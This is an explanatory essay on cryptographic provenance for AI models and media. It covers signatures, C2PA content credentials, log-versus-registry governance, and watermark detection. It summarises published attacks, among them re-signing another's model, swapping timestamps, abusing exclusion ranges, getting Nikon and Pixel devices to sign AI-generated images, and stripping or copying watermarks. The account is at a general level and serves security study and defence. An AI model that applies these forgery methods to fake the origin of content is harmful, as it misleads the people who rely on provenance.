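# Does cryptographic provenance for AI models and content need registries that settle disputes?

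## What is AI provenance, and what would a registry add?

AI provenance is the record of where an AI model or a piece of content came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for AI agents, separates the provenance of a system (which model, trained on what data, deployed by whom) from that of its output. Companies already publish records of both kinds. OpenAI embeds signed provenance data in the images DALL·E 3 generates. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

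Most of these records depend on cryptography, which can show that a file is intact and that a particular key signed it. Landowners have long relied on registries, which are institutions that keep a record and also check entries, correct them or decide between rival claims. Whether AI provenance needs such an institution too is an open question.

### Two valid signatures on one model

Suppose two companies, Northfield and Quay, offer the same AI model for sale, with files identical to the last bit. Each company has signed the files and says that its own engineers trained the model. A buyer checks both signatures, and both checks pass.

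Neither company has broken any cryptography to get this result. It follows from what hashes and signatures are.

A hash is a short number computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a 64-character number beginning d7a8fbb3. Changing "dog" to "cog" produces a number beginning e4c4d8f3, with no visible relation to the first. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so in practice comparing hashes is as good as comparing the files.

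A digital signature is a value showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved particular data. The signer keeps the secret key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for AI models in which the signer lists all the model's files with their hashes and then signs the list.

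Write $M$ for the model files and $H(M)$ for their hash. Northfield has a public key $p_N$ and a signature $s_N$; Quay has $p_Q$ and $s_Q$. The buyer's program computes

$$\mathrm{Verify}(p_N, H(M), s_N) = \text{true}, \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(p_Q, H(M), s_Q) = \text{true}.$$

Each check takes a public key, a hash and a signature as inputs. The inputs do not include the identity of whoever trained the model or the other company's signature, so more computing power would not help the buyer distinguish between the two companies.

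Anyone can produce half of this situation in a few minutes. In the tutorial in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a free signing tool, readers download BERT, a language model that Google trained, and sign it under their own identity. This isn't improper, since a distributor might sign somebody else's model to vouch that its copy is intact. *We sign code now* (2022), by the security firm Trail of Bits, says of Sigstore's Python program that "you can sign anything".

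Cryptographers have long known about the underlying limit. Pornin and Stern (2005), in *Digital Signatures Do Not Guarantee Exclusive Ownership*, pointed out that a signature carries trust from a key to the data, but some applications need to trace the data back to one key, which the usual signature schemes don't guarantee. ("Ownership" here means a technical property of keys, not legal title.) Stebila, in *Double-authentication-preventing signatures*, notes that ordinary schemes also lack any uniqueness condition, so even a single trusted authority can certify two conflicting things, by accident or under pressure. Stebila's remedy is a special kind of signature aimed at an authority that contradicts itself. It would not help the buyer here, because Northfield and Quay are each consistent and contradict only each other.

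### Putting names and dates to keys

A public key is only a long number. To connect it with Northfield, the buyer needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named person, organisation, product or device. A certificate authority checks identities and issues certificates. Web browsers depend on the same arrangement. PyPI's *Security model*, written for users of the main public library of Python code, explains that certificate authorities bind a website's domain name to its public key.

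Anybody can run a certificate authority, so a verifying program keeps a trust list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry body behind the main standard for signed provenance data in media files, has its own list. Any organisation that runs a certificate authority can join the list if it meets the coalition's published requirements (C2PA, 2025). Not all signers use an authority, though. The model-signing format that Maruseac and colleagues describe also accepts bare keys and certificates that signers issue to themselves, in which case no outsider has checked the signer's name.

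If a thief copies a signing key, the authority can revoke the certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires. Once a certificate has expired, a verifier looking at an old file needs to know whether it was signed before the expiry. A trusted timestamp provides this evidence. It is a statement, signed by a third party, that certain data existed at a certain time.

Timestamps alone can't show whether Northfield or Quay trained the model. If Quay's timestamp is a week older, that proves only that Quay's signed data existed by that date. A thief who hurries can easily get a timestamp before a developer who sees no reason to hurry.

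### Signals in the content itself

Signatures usually accompany a file, and people can detach them. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), a study of provenance as evidence in court, states that forging a signed block of provenance data is computationally infeasible, but that removing or replacing the block defeats the method.

Watermarks and fingerprints are partial answers to that. A watermark is a hidden signal that a detector can find. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that, for pictures, one program embeds the signal by altering the image slightly and another extracts it, sometimes even after edits. A fingerprint is a pattern computed from the content without adding anything to it, which an investigator compares with a database of stored patterns. The fingerprints that Young and colleagues study are designed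 to tolerate small edits, which would completely change a cryptographic hash.

Models can carry watermarks too, either in their weights (the numbers adjusted during training) or in their behaviour, such as a distinctive reply to a secret prompt. Researchers can also try to infer a model's ancestry without a watermark. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes these methods as possible to circumvent but informative in many cases. They provide evidence of origin, which someone still has to interpret.

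### Four questions under one word

People who ask about provenance may want to know whether a file has changed, who signed it, whether the signer's claims are true, or who is entitled to the model or content.

Cryptography alone settles only whether the file has changed since it was signed. The buyer checks this by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the signed one, and Northfield and Quay both pass.

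A signature can be mathematically traced to a key, but linking that key to a name depends on whoever checked the name. Sigstore's *Threat Model* says that, in normal operation, a valid signature guarantees that the signer logged in under a given identity at a given time. It does not guarantee that the account was free of intruders, or that the signer should have signed that file. The buyer must also know which name to look for. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions give users the exact IBM address to check for. Without such guidance, a user would learn only that somebody had signed. Under a plan from OpenSSF, the foundation behind the model-signing format, websites that host models would sign each upload with the uploader's account identity. That would make signatures far more common, but each would name the uploader, who may not be the maker.

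Checking a signature doesn't test whether the signer's statement is true. C2PA says that its signed records involve no judgment about whether the provenance data is true, only about whether it is well formed, untampered with and signed by someone on a known trust list. False statements about AI models are also unusually hard to expose. Engineers who doubt a claim about ordinary compiled software can in principle rebuild the program and compare the results. But AI training involves randomness, so according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), nobody can reconstruct its history afterwards. The paper describes the record the trainer kept at the time as the only authoritative account, which means that in a dispute this account comes from one of the parties.

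Entitlement is a matter of law, and the party that owns the rights to a model may not be the one that made it. Northfield's engineers may have trained the model while Quay owns the rights because it commissioned and paid for the work. Lawyers also distinguish rights by whom they bind. A personal right binds particular people, such as the other party to a contract, while a property right binds everyone. The buyer was not party to any agreement between Northfield and Quay, so it wants to know who holds the property right.

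The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives the example that company A cannot release a model and pass it off as B's if B signs everything it makes. Signing does help against this kind of impersonation. But in the dispute between Northfield and Quay, one of them has put its own name on the other's model, and the victim's signature does not prevent that.

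### A log is not a registry

A log keeps entries in order and exposes tampering, but it does not judge whether the entries are true. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as a standard in June 2026, sets out a general design for such logs. A signer submits a signed statement about a product. The log's operator verifies the signature, applies any other admission rules it has announced, adds the statement to the sequence and issues a receipt. Nobody can delete or reorder entries unnoticed, and everyone with access sees the same sequence. The standard allows different signers to make "even conflicting" statements about one product, so Northfield and Quay would each get a receipt, and readers would have to choose whom to trust.

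A registry adds judgment to the record. It may do some or all of the following:

- Check at entry. An official might ask Northfield for its training records before listing the model under its name.
- Rank claims, by a rule such as "the earlier filing prevails".
- Correct an entry that turns out to be wrong.
- Compensate people who lose money through its mistakes.
- Decide between rival claimants, in a way that strangers to the dispute can rely on.

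The line between a log and a registry is a little blurred, since a log with strict admission rules already does some checking. The clearest test is whether anyone has the power to declare one of two properly signed entries wrong. Land systems include both kinds. Under deed recording, a public office files documents and courts decide later who owns the land, while under title registration, an official reviews each transfer and the register itself establishes the owner.

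Engineers use "registry" in two other senses, neither of which involves deciding who made a model. In machine learning, a "model registry" is a catalogue for storing and versioning models, such as the Hugging Face Hub. Blockchain developers use the word for a program that writes entries to a shared ledger.

### The case for signatures and the case for a decider

Supporters of the first position hold that signatures and open logs are enough, with courts as a fallback. CoSAI recommends that producers make signed claims and that consumers decide which producers to believe. Consumers then trust a producer less if it turns out to have lied. CoSAI sees the absence of "strong formal systems" as an advantage, because consumers who set their own rules can react more easily when something goes wrong. According to the IETF standard, transparency does not prevent dishonest signers "but it holds them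 accountable". A false statement in a public log stays visible under its signer's name, which strengthens the incentive to be honest.

In much everyday use, there are no rival claims to settle. A firm that wants IBM's model needs to know that the file is IBM's, and it can confirm this by checking IBM's signature. A registry would add expense and delay for that firm, and a mistaken ruling by the registry would harm more people than one customer's mistaken trust.

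Some designers would add financial incentives. *Trustless Provenance Trees* (2026), which proposes recording the ancestry of digital works on a blockchain, concedes that the ledger alone cannot resolve disputes over attribution. It therefore adds rules that always leave a claimant worse off for making a false claim than an honest one, so that nobody has to judge disputes. This works only if claimants respond to the incentives as the paper assumes.

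The opposing position is that lasting trust needs a body that decides between conflicting claims. Its supporters can draw on the economist Benito Arruñada, who studies land registries. In *Prospects of Blockchain in Contract and Property* (2020), he observes that two contradictory chains of deeds to the same land often coexist, each internally consistent. Turning one of them into a right that binds everyone takes an independent adjudicator, who must also protect people who appear in neither chain. In his account, storing documents is easy for a registry compared with producing reliable information, which requires removing contradictions from the record and stopping new transactions that conflict with existing rights.

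Arruñada recounts an episode that supports both positions. In June 2016 someone exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund run by code on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $60 million worth of Ethereum's currency. Ethereum's developers changed the software to reverse the transfers. Dissenters kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic, on the principle that nobody should rewrite the record. But one of Ethereum Classic's lead developers said that recourse for financial crime "needs to take place through normal channels", meaning the law. This matches almost exactly the first position, that the log should be left alone and courts should deal with wrongdoing. It also supports Arruñada's position, because even the dissenters needed someone outside the ledger to decide who owned the money.

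Arruñada's argument is about land and companies, so applying it to AI models is an analogy. He exempts assets such as cash and cryptocurrency, which belong to whoever holds them. A model file is not like cash, because Northfield and Quay can both hold perfect copies. It is not much like land either, because two companies can run the same model without interfering with each other. A dispute over who made it can therefore go unresolved for years and may never need to be settled.

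Arruñada accepts either a registry or a court as the adjudicator, so under both positions somebody decides in the end. They differ over what should happen before a case reaches a judge, and over how many outsiders need an answer by then. A buyer who has dealt with Northfield for ten years can rely on its signature, but a bank that knows neither company and is asked to lend against the model has two valid signatures and no way to choose between them.

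## What does a content credential prove about a picture or video?

A content credential is a block of signed provenance data that accompanies a picture, video or other media file under the C2PA standard. A valid credential shows that a particular product, such as a camera model or an image editor, signed statements about the file. It also shows that nobody has since changed the parts of the file that the signature covers. As with any signature, it doesn't show that the statements are true.

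Many people can now read these credentials on their phones because Google has added them to its Android messaging app, as Sood reported in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (2026). A user presses on a photo and opens its information page to see how it was made or edited. Sood notes that the feature shows nothing for a file without a credential.

### From the shutter to the signature

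Suppose a photographer, Amara, takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, works through a case like this, and Perry and Scouten (2025), in *C2PA & CAWG*, describe the same parts in plainer terms. The camera does the following:

1. It writes assertions, which are single statements about the picture. One might give the camera's model and another the time and place.
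2. It computes a hash of the picture's bytes and stores the hash as a further assertion. This binds the credential to one file. The camera can leave some bytes out of the calculation, and C2PA calls these bytes the exclusion range.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim. Each credential has exactly one claim, which also names the product that made it.
4. It signs the claim with its secret key and attaches its certificate.
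5. It may ask a timestamp authority for a trusted timestamp. Cameras can sign without an internet connection, but this step usually needs one.
6. It embeds the whole package, called the manifest, in the image file.

Write $F$ for the bytes of the file, $E$ for the exclusion range, $C$ for the claim and $t$ for the time. Leaving out some detail, the camera and the timestamp authority (TSA) compute

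$$h = H(F \setminus E), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{camera}}, C), \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{TSA}}, (H(\sigma), t)).$$

The claim $C$ refers to the hash $h$, so if anyone changes a byte outside $E$, the hash will no longer match. The timestamp $\tau$ depends on the signature $\sigma$, but not vice versa.

If Amara's newspaper crops the picture, its editing program can write a new manifest that cites the original photo as an "ingredient". According to C2PA's *FAQs*, fully verifying the original requires the original's own data, so a reader who has only the cropped version can confirm only that the editing program checked the original at the time of the edit.

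### What a validator checks

A validator is a program that reads manifests and reports whether they are sound. In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the validator finds the active manifest and its claim, then checks, in order, the signature, the timestamp, any revocation information, the assertions, the ingredients and the picture itself.

Checking the signature includes following a chain of certificates. A certificate authority signs the camera's certificate, and a higher authority may sign that authority's own certificate. The validator follows these signatures upward until it reaches an authority on its trust list. If it never reaches one, the signature may still be mathematically valid, but no authority on the list has vouched for the signer.

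People have made false credentials without breaking any cryptography, by getting a genuine device to sign the wrong picture. A signer can also lie. C2PA tells the public that faking a credential "would require breaking current cryptographic standards", which is true of a forger who has no access to a signing key. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) shows that a file's credential can also contradict its watermark.

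### The signer is usually a product

Amara's name doesn't have to appear in her credential. The certificate belongs to her camera, and the core standard has no way to attribute a picture to a person or organisation. C2PA left this out to protect privacy, since some photographers have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Scott Perry, who helped design C2PA's certification program, explained in a May 2025 talk that C2PA distinguishes "created" assertions from "gathered" ones. A created assertion records something that happened inside the product, such as the camera taking a picture. A gathered assertion comes from outside, and Perry's example is a person's statement that he took the picture. C2PA takes no responsibility for gathered assertions. This account comes from ToIP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary of the talk that Google's NotebookLM wrote and Perry verified.

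A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, has written an optional extension that adds a second signature for the creator. An organisation such as a newspaper can sign with its own certificate. Individuals seldom have one, so Perry and Scouten describe how a company like Adobe could gather evidence about a person, such as social media accounts or an identity document, and vouch for it. The reader then relies on that company's checks.

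IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, publishes a separate list of verified news publishers. It excludes any certificate that a software vendor uses to sign for several organisations, because listing that certificate would make all of them verified publishers. The rule is sensible, and it is the kind of judgment that somebody has to make before the cryptography can be useful.

None of these signatures establishes who owns a picture. According to the ToIP summary, C2PA doesn't define ownership or copyright, and another group, JPEG Trust, is working on a copyright standard. Suppose a thief removes the manifest from Amara's photo and signs the picture again with different assertions, an attack that *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* describes. Both copies then have valid credentials, as with the model that Northfield and Quay both signed. If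 Amara's copy has the earlier timestamp, she has good evidence against the thief. But a validator examines one file at a time, so the evidence helps only if someone finds and compares both copies.

### Who decides which signers count

C2PA's charter puts a steering committee in charge of the project. Ordinary members can join working groups but have no seat on the committee, which must approve anyone new who joins C2PA. The committee also governs the conformance program, which certifies products. According to ToIP, a task force handles the daily administration.

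The program publishes lists of the products it has certified, the certificate authorities that may issue certificates to those products, and the authorities that issue timestamps. Goedecke, a blogger who wrote a broadly favourable account of the standard, counted only 26 certificates on the official trust list.

That list is also new. C2PA's January 2024 specification provided for an official list, but until the conformance program began, early products relied on an interim one that C2PA describes as "internally maintained & unofficial". C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, so no new certificates can be added. Existing certificates work until they expire, and pictures signed before then still count as valid under what C2PA calls its legacy trust model. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a guide from the group that publishes open-source tools for the standard, says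 C2PA's own public checking website was still using the interim list after the freeze. Accepting that list is optional for validators, so two correctly working validators can disagree about the same old photograph.

Certified products also receive an assurance level, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines as the level of confidence that a product's claims reflect its intended behaviour. The certificate authority writes the level into the product's certificate, where validators can read it. Level 2, the higher of the two levels in use, concerns how well the product protects its keys and resists tampering. A Level 2 camera is therefore no more likely than a Level 1 camera to have been pointed at a real event.

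Sources disagree about how carefully C2PA checks products. Applicants sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and documents about their security, and answer questions from staff. The certificate authority SSL.com tells customers in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that a technical evaluation confirms that the product implements the specification correctly. Shortly before the program launched in June 2025, Perry was more cautious, saying in quotations published by ToIP that companies would at first assert their own compliance because "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable".

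C2PA planned to improve on this. In November 2025, Perry and Scouten showed a schedule that listed four assurance levels and independent assessment for the second quarter of 2026, followed by a question mark. By August 2026, C2PA had still not defined any level above Level 2.

### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw. He used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one, to get a valid signature on a picture from a second camera that had no C2PA certificate. Within weeks, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, he had generated a picture of a pug flying an airliner and got the Z6 III to sign an exact digital copy of it as a photograph.

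Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate. Later that month Nikon told users it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, so they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance.

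Genuine photographs lost their credentials along with the fake picture of the pug, because revoking a certificate affects every picture a camera has signed with it. Under C2PA, a timestamp can show that a signature predates the revocation, and the Content Authenticity Initiative says that validators can then accept the signature even though the certificate is no longer valid. That works when the owner knows the day a thief took the key. It would have helped Nikon little, because its camera could sign false pictures from the day the feature arrived, and a forgery from the first week would also have had a valid timestamp.

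A registry with power over individual entries could in theory have removed only the false pictures. Someone would have had to examine each picture, however, and most were probably of interest only to the photographer. Nikon's blanket revocation was crude but required no investigation.

Revocation also worked only if validators checked for it. The common software tools included code for this check but did not run it by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed validation. He asked the developers of one tool to run the check by default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done "everything they possibly could".

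The problem persisted after it was publicized. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, submitted one of Horshack's signed AI images to two certified validators months after the revocation. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, while a tool called Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

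The dates conflict. Golaszewski and colleagues put the revocation in November 2025 and the test more than six months later, which would be May 2026 at the earliest, but their summary is dated 23 April 2026. PetaPixel's account shows that a forced check already rejected the images in September 2025, and six months from then would fit. Perhaps Nikon revoked its certificates in stages. On either date, Adobe's tool was accepting a signature months after Nikon had revoked the certificate behind it.

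### Five security goals

The Nikon test was a small part of a study by the same team, most of whom work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. One author works at the US National Security Agency. Another, Neal Krawetz, had been criticising C2PA publicly for some time. The team published the full study in April 2026 and revised it in June. It covers version 2.2 of the specification, several widely used validators and version 0.1 of the conformance program. A shorter summary for policymakers extends the criticism to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

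Part of the work used formal methods, in which researchers describe a protocol mathematically and use software to search for the ways it can run when an attacker interferes. Golaszewski and colleagues say they were the first to do this for C2PA's core protocols.

Researchers found two security goals in C2PA's specifications and added three that they think any system of this kind needs. They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five.

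| Goal | Source | What a validator should do | Failure that the researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | Detect tampering with the credential | Accepts credentials from keys that are known to be compromised |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Detect changes outside the exclusion range | The same |
| Timestamp agreement | Researchers | Agree with the camera on the timestamp | Accepts a substitute timestamp |
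| Validator consistency | Researchers | Agree with other validators that use the same rules and lists | Contradicts another certified validator |
| Strong file integrity | Researchers | Detect a change to any part of the file | Misses changes inside the exclusion range |

In the formulas above, the signature $\sigma$ does not depend on the timestamp $\tau$, so an attacker can remove $\tau$ and attach another timestamp to the same signature. The researchers did this to a test image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. An honest timestamp authority attests only to the present moment, so the substitute date will be later than the true one. A photograph of an old flood could then appear to have been taken during today's. This matters for news pictures because old images often resurface with new captions.

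The exclusion range lets people remove private details, such as a location, after signing, and some file formats require it. A PNG image, for example, contains checksums that a program must update after inserting the signature. If the signature also covered those checksums, each would depend on the other.

Nobody can detect changes to the bytes that the signature excludes. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stored a photo's GPS location in those bytes. The researchers changed the location in one picture, and a certified validator displayed the false location next to a valid signature. In October 2026 David Buchanan, a security researcher, showed that a dishonest signer could abuse exclusions much more seriously. His *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) presents a photo of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers and a genuine timestamp from hours before the draw. The signature covered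 none of the picture, so Buchanan could edit in the numbers after the draw, and none of the validators that he could find reported a problem.

Golaszewski and colleagues consider revocation failures the most serious because they undermine all five goals. C2PA made checking for revocation optional to protect privacy, since a validator that asks an authority about a certificate may reveal what its user is looking at. C2PA also forbids the main alternative, downloading a complete list of revoked certificates. The researchers argue that this forbidden method is the more private one, because downloading the whole list reveals less than asking about one certificate.

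Authentic, unaltered files can also fail validation. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. In the specification's worked example, by contrast, a camera's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential that lasts only 12 months is of little use to them.

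C2PA never adopted strong file integrity as a goal, so critics can fault that design choice but can't accuse it of breaking a promise. Whether it achieves claim integrity depends on how one reads the goal. When a forger signs with a compromised key, nobody has tampered with the claim since it was signed. C2PA could say that it still detects the tampering it undertook to detect, and that keeping keys safe is a different problem. This defence wouldn't satisfy a newspaper editor, who sees the word "valid" and has no way of knowing that the key was compromised.

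The study's harshest finding about governance is that C2PA certifies products without technical review, relying mostly on what companies report about themselves. Perry had said something similar about the launch. The finding is compatible with C2PA's statement that it vets applicants, if vetting means reading their documents, but it fits less well with SSL.com's description. The researchers examined an early version of the program, and C2PA could answer much of this criticism by introducing independent assessment.

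C2PA has fixed some of the problems. Version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026, adopted some of the team's suggestions, as did Google's Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the team's concerns, and Buchanan's lottery ticket shows that the exclusion range was still a weakness in October. Buchanan proposes that C2PA specify which parts of each file format a signer may exclude and require validators to enforce the rule. This and most of the team's other recommendations are engineering changes that would need a competent standards body but not a tribunal.

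The researchers call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, where people are most likely to dispute a picture.

### Signing at the sensor

The Nikon Z6 III signed image data that had not come from its own sensor. Signing the data earlier, as it leaves the sensor, should prevent this.

Apple announced such a feature, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Apple says the feature signs photo data at the moment of capture, so that people can verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomed it. Gregory's organisation, the human rights group WITNESS, began building similar tools with the Guardian Project about fifteen years earlier, after people dismissed genuine footage from Syria and elsewhere as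 fake. A credential can serve that purpose without stopping every forger, as long as it gives an honest witness better evidence than her word.

Phones need the extra protection. In August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated image that C2PA's tools accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the Level 2 rating. Buchanan explains in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026) that an attacker who takes full control of an Android phone can't extract the signing key from its secure chip, but doesn't need to, because the chip will sign whatever the phone sends it. A system that ties the key to the sensor would remove this weakness, if it works as designed. Writing before Apple's announcement, Buchanan expected Apple to have a significant advantage because it controls both the hardware and the software.

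Buchanan also expected attackers to respond by photographing screens. The sensor, the key and the signature would all work correctly, and the result would be an authentic photograph of a fake picture. Goedecke thinks a forger would have to take care to make such a photo look real, which is some protection against casual fraud but less against a government or a well-funded campaign. Krawetz describes another attack, in which someone with a camera development kit feeds the camera an image in place of the sensor's data. Whether that would work against Apple's design depends on how tightly Apple has linked the sensor to the key.

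Sensor signing also covers only the original capture. Newspapers crop and brighten their pictures, and after that a reader must either get the original for comparison or trust the editing program's signature. The sensor's signature doesn't establish whether the flood in Amara's picture was in the town named in the caption, or whether Amara was working for an agency that owns the photo. Older cameras will remain in use for years, so a missing sensor signature won't be a reason to reject a picture.

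### Remedies for a false credential

Suppose a forger makes a picture of a shopkeeper looting a flooded store, and the picture has a valid credential from a certified camera. The shopkeeper wants someone to declare the credential false.

C2PA can remove a certificate authority or a product from its lists, and a certificate authority can revoke a camera's certificate. But C2PA's lists contain companies and products, so they have no entry for the shopkeeper's picture that C2PA could correct. Removing the camera model would affect everyone who owns one.

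According to ToIP, the program's legal agreements do include mediation and other ways to resolve disputes. These agreements are contracts between C2PA and the companies it governs, which are certificate authorities and makers of products that write or read credentials. A camera maker that disagrees with C2PA about its certification is a party to such a contract, but the shopkeeper isn't, and a contract ordinarily gives rights only to those who signed it and anyone they meant to benefit.

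Compensation from C2PA also looks unlikely. The licence terms of an older version of its specification place the entire risk of using the material on implementers and users, and disclaim liability for lost profits and indirect losses. Those terms concern the specification, so they don't determine what a camera maker or certificate authority might owe under consumer law or the law of negligence.

The shopkeeper could sue the forger for defamation, if anyone can identify them. The credential may not help with that, since it identifies a camera and not its user. A court could hear evidence about where the shopkeeper was that day and rule on whether the picture is true, and no part of C2PA does this. The ruling would take months or years, and validators would have no way to learn of it.

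Complaining to the website that displays the picture is faster. When Buchanan uploaded a forged video, YouTube labelled it "captured with a camera". After Buchanan publicised the forgery, the label disappeared, apparently because someone at Google removed it by hand. Buchanan then linked to another forged video in its place.

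## Can a watermark settle where content came from?

The shopkeeper a forger framed as a looter may find better evidence in the picture itself than in its credential. If the forger used Google's image generator, the picture probably contains a watermark that Google's software can detect. A watermark can be strong evidence that an AI system made or edited a picture, but it can't settle the matter alone, because people can remove watermarks and sometimes copy them, and the company behind the AI system usually controls the detector.

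Watermarks have already exposed at least one prominent hoax. After US senator Mitch McConnell went into hospital in June 2026, a fake picture of him circulated on several platforms. The watermark survived even when people shared screenshots of the picture, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

### How a detector finds a mark

SynthID is Google's family of watermarks. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for pictures, which Google had by then applied to more than ten billion images and video frames. Its encoder, which embeds the mark, works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any image generator. Other designers build the mark into the generator itself, or into the random noise that the generator starts from.

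Google trains the encoder and the decoder, the program that detects the mark, on altered pictures so that the mark will survive ordinary handling. Its engineers test the mark against 30 basic changes, including rotation, compression and photo-app filters. The mark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that might show whose system made the picture. A version for outside companies holds 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

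The decoder produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a detection. A lower threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also flags more pictures that never had one. Detection is therefore a statistical test, unlike a digital signature check, which passes or fails without a threshold.

### The odds of a chance match

A detector for a 256-bit watermark might require 75% of the bits, or 192, to match. The decoder will also read 256 bits from an unmarked picture, and about half of them will match by chance.

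Suppose each bit behaves like an independent toss of a fair coin, and let $X_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ matches and 0 if it doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often an average of $n$ such tosses can exceed one half by $t$ or more:

$$P\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \ge \frac{1}{2} + t\right) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Here $n = 256$ and $t = 0.25$, so the exponent is $-2 \times 256 \times 0.0625 = -32$. An unmarked picture reaches the threshold by chance with probability at most $e^{-32}$, or about 1.3 in $10^{14}$. In a search through ten billion unmarked pictures, the chance of any false match would be at most about one in 8,000.

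Real detectors offer weaker guarantees. Gowal and colleagues warn that decoded bits usually don't behave like fair coins, so they compare a suspect picture's score with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked. If $k$ of $m$ such pictures score at least as high as the suspect, they estimate the probability of a chance result as

$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}.$$

With a million comparison pictures, $p$ can't fall below about one in a million, however good the match.

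Both calculations give the probability that an unmarked picture would look marked by accident. They don't account for a forger who copies a mark on purpose. If one picture in a million had a copied mark, copied marks would outnumber the chance matches in the 256-bit example by about 80 million to one. The calculations also don't help identify an AI picture whose mark someone has removed.

### Removing a mark

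In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a removal method on nine image watermarks. They assumed an attacker who has a public image-generating model but knows nothing about the watermark and can't use its detector. The attack reduced the share of correct bits to 53.14% on average, when guessing would give 50%. For a 256-bit mark, that is about 136 matching bits, far below the 192 in the example. The attack left no visible damage, and a faster version took half a second per picture.

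The team also attacked 20 pictures marked with SynthID, and all 20 escaped detection. The sample is small enough that the mark could still survive about one attack in seven. But Google's stated aim was to make large-scale attacks too expensive, and half a second of computing costs very little. Whoever spread the McConnell picture probably didn't try to remove the mark, since SynthID can withstand screenshots.

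Text is harder to mark. A common approach nudges an AI model's word choices, so a short passage gives the detector little to count. In a simplified scheme where each word choice counts as one bit, a passage with 16 choices would reach the 75% threshold by luck about 4% of the time. Young and colleagues report that every text watermarking method is vulnerable to paraphrasing, whether by hand or with software.

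A missing watermark is weak evidence that content was made without AI. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, treats a SynthID mark as a very strong sign that AI was used, but notes that its absence can simply mean the maker used a different tool.

### Putting a mark on a real picture

Someone who wants to discredit Amara's genuine photograph of the flood would instead try to make it look AI-generated. The 2025 survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* describes attacks that copy a valid mark from an AI-generated image to an unmarked one. Researchers have demonstrated these attacks against two academic schemes, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, and one forgery method needs only one marked image. Young and colleagues consider copying a mark difficult but possible.

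Evidence about forging SynthID is thinner. Weatherbed (2026) reported in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that a software developer claimed to be able to insert SynthID marks into other pictures. Google said the claim was untrue.

Gowal and colleagues describe two defences. The encoder fits each mark to the content of its picture, so a mark lifted from one picture should not work on another. The company can also keep a database of fingerprints from the pictures its systems generate, and require a suspect picture to match one. But storage is expensive and false matches become more common as the database grows, so a company would keep each fingerprint only for a limited time. After that, it could no longer use the fingerprint to tell a forgery from its own old output.

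A simpler method requires no forgery. An attacker can open Amara's photo in an AI editing program and change a small patch of sky, and the program will add a genuine mark. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that a SynthID mark means Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of the picture. That would be true of Amara's photo, but a reader who saw only an AI label might conclude that the flood never happened.

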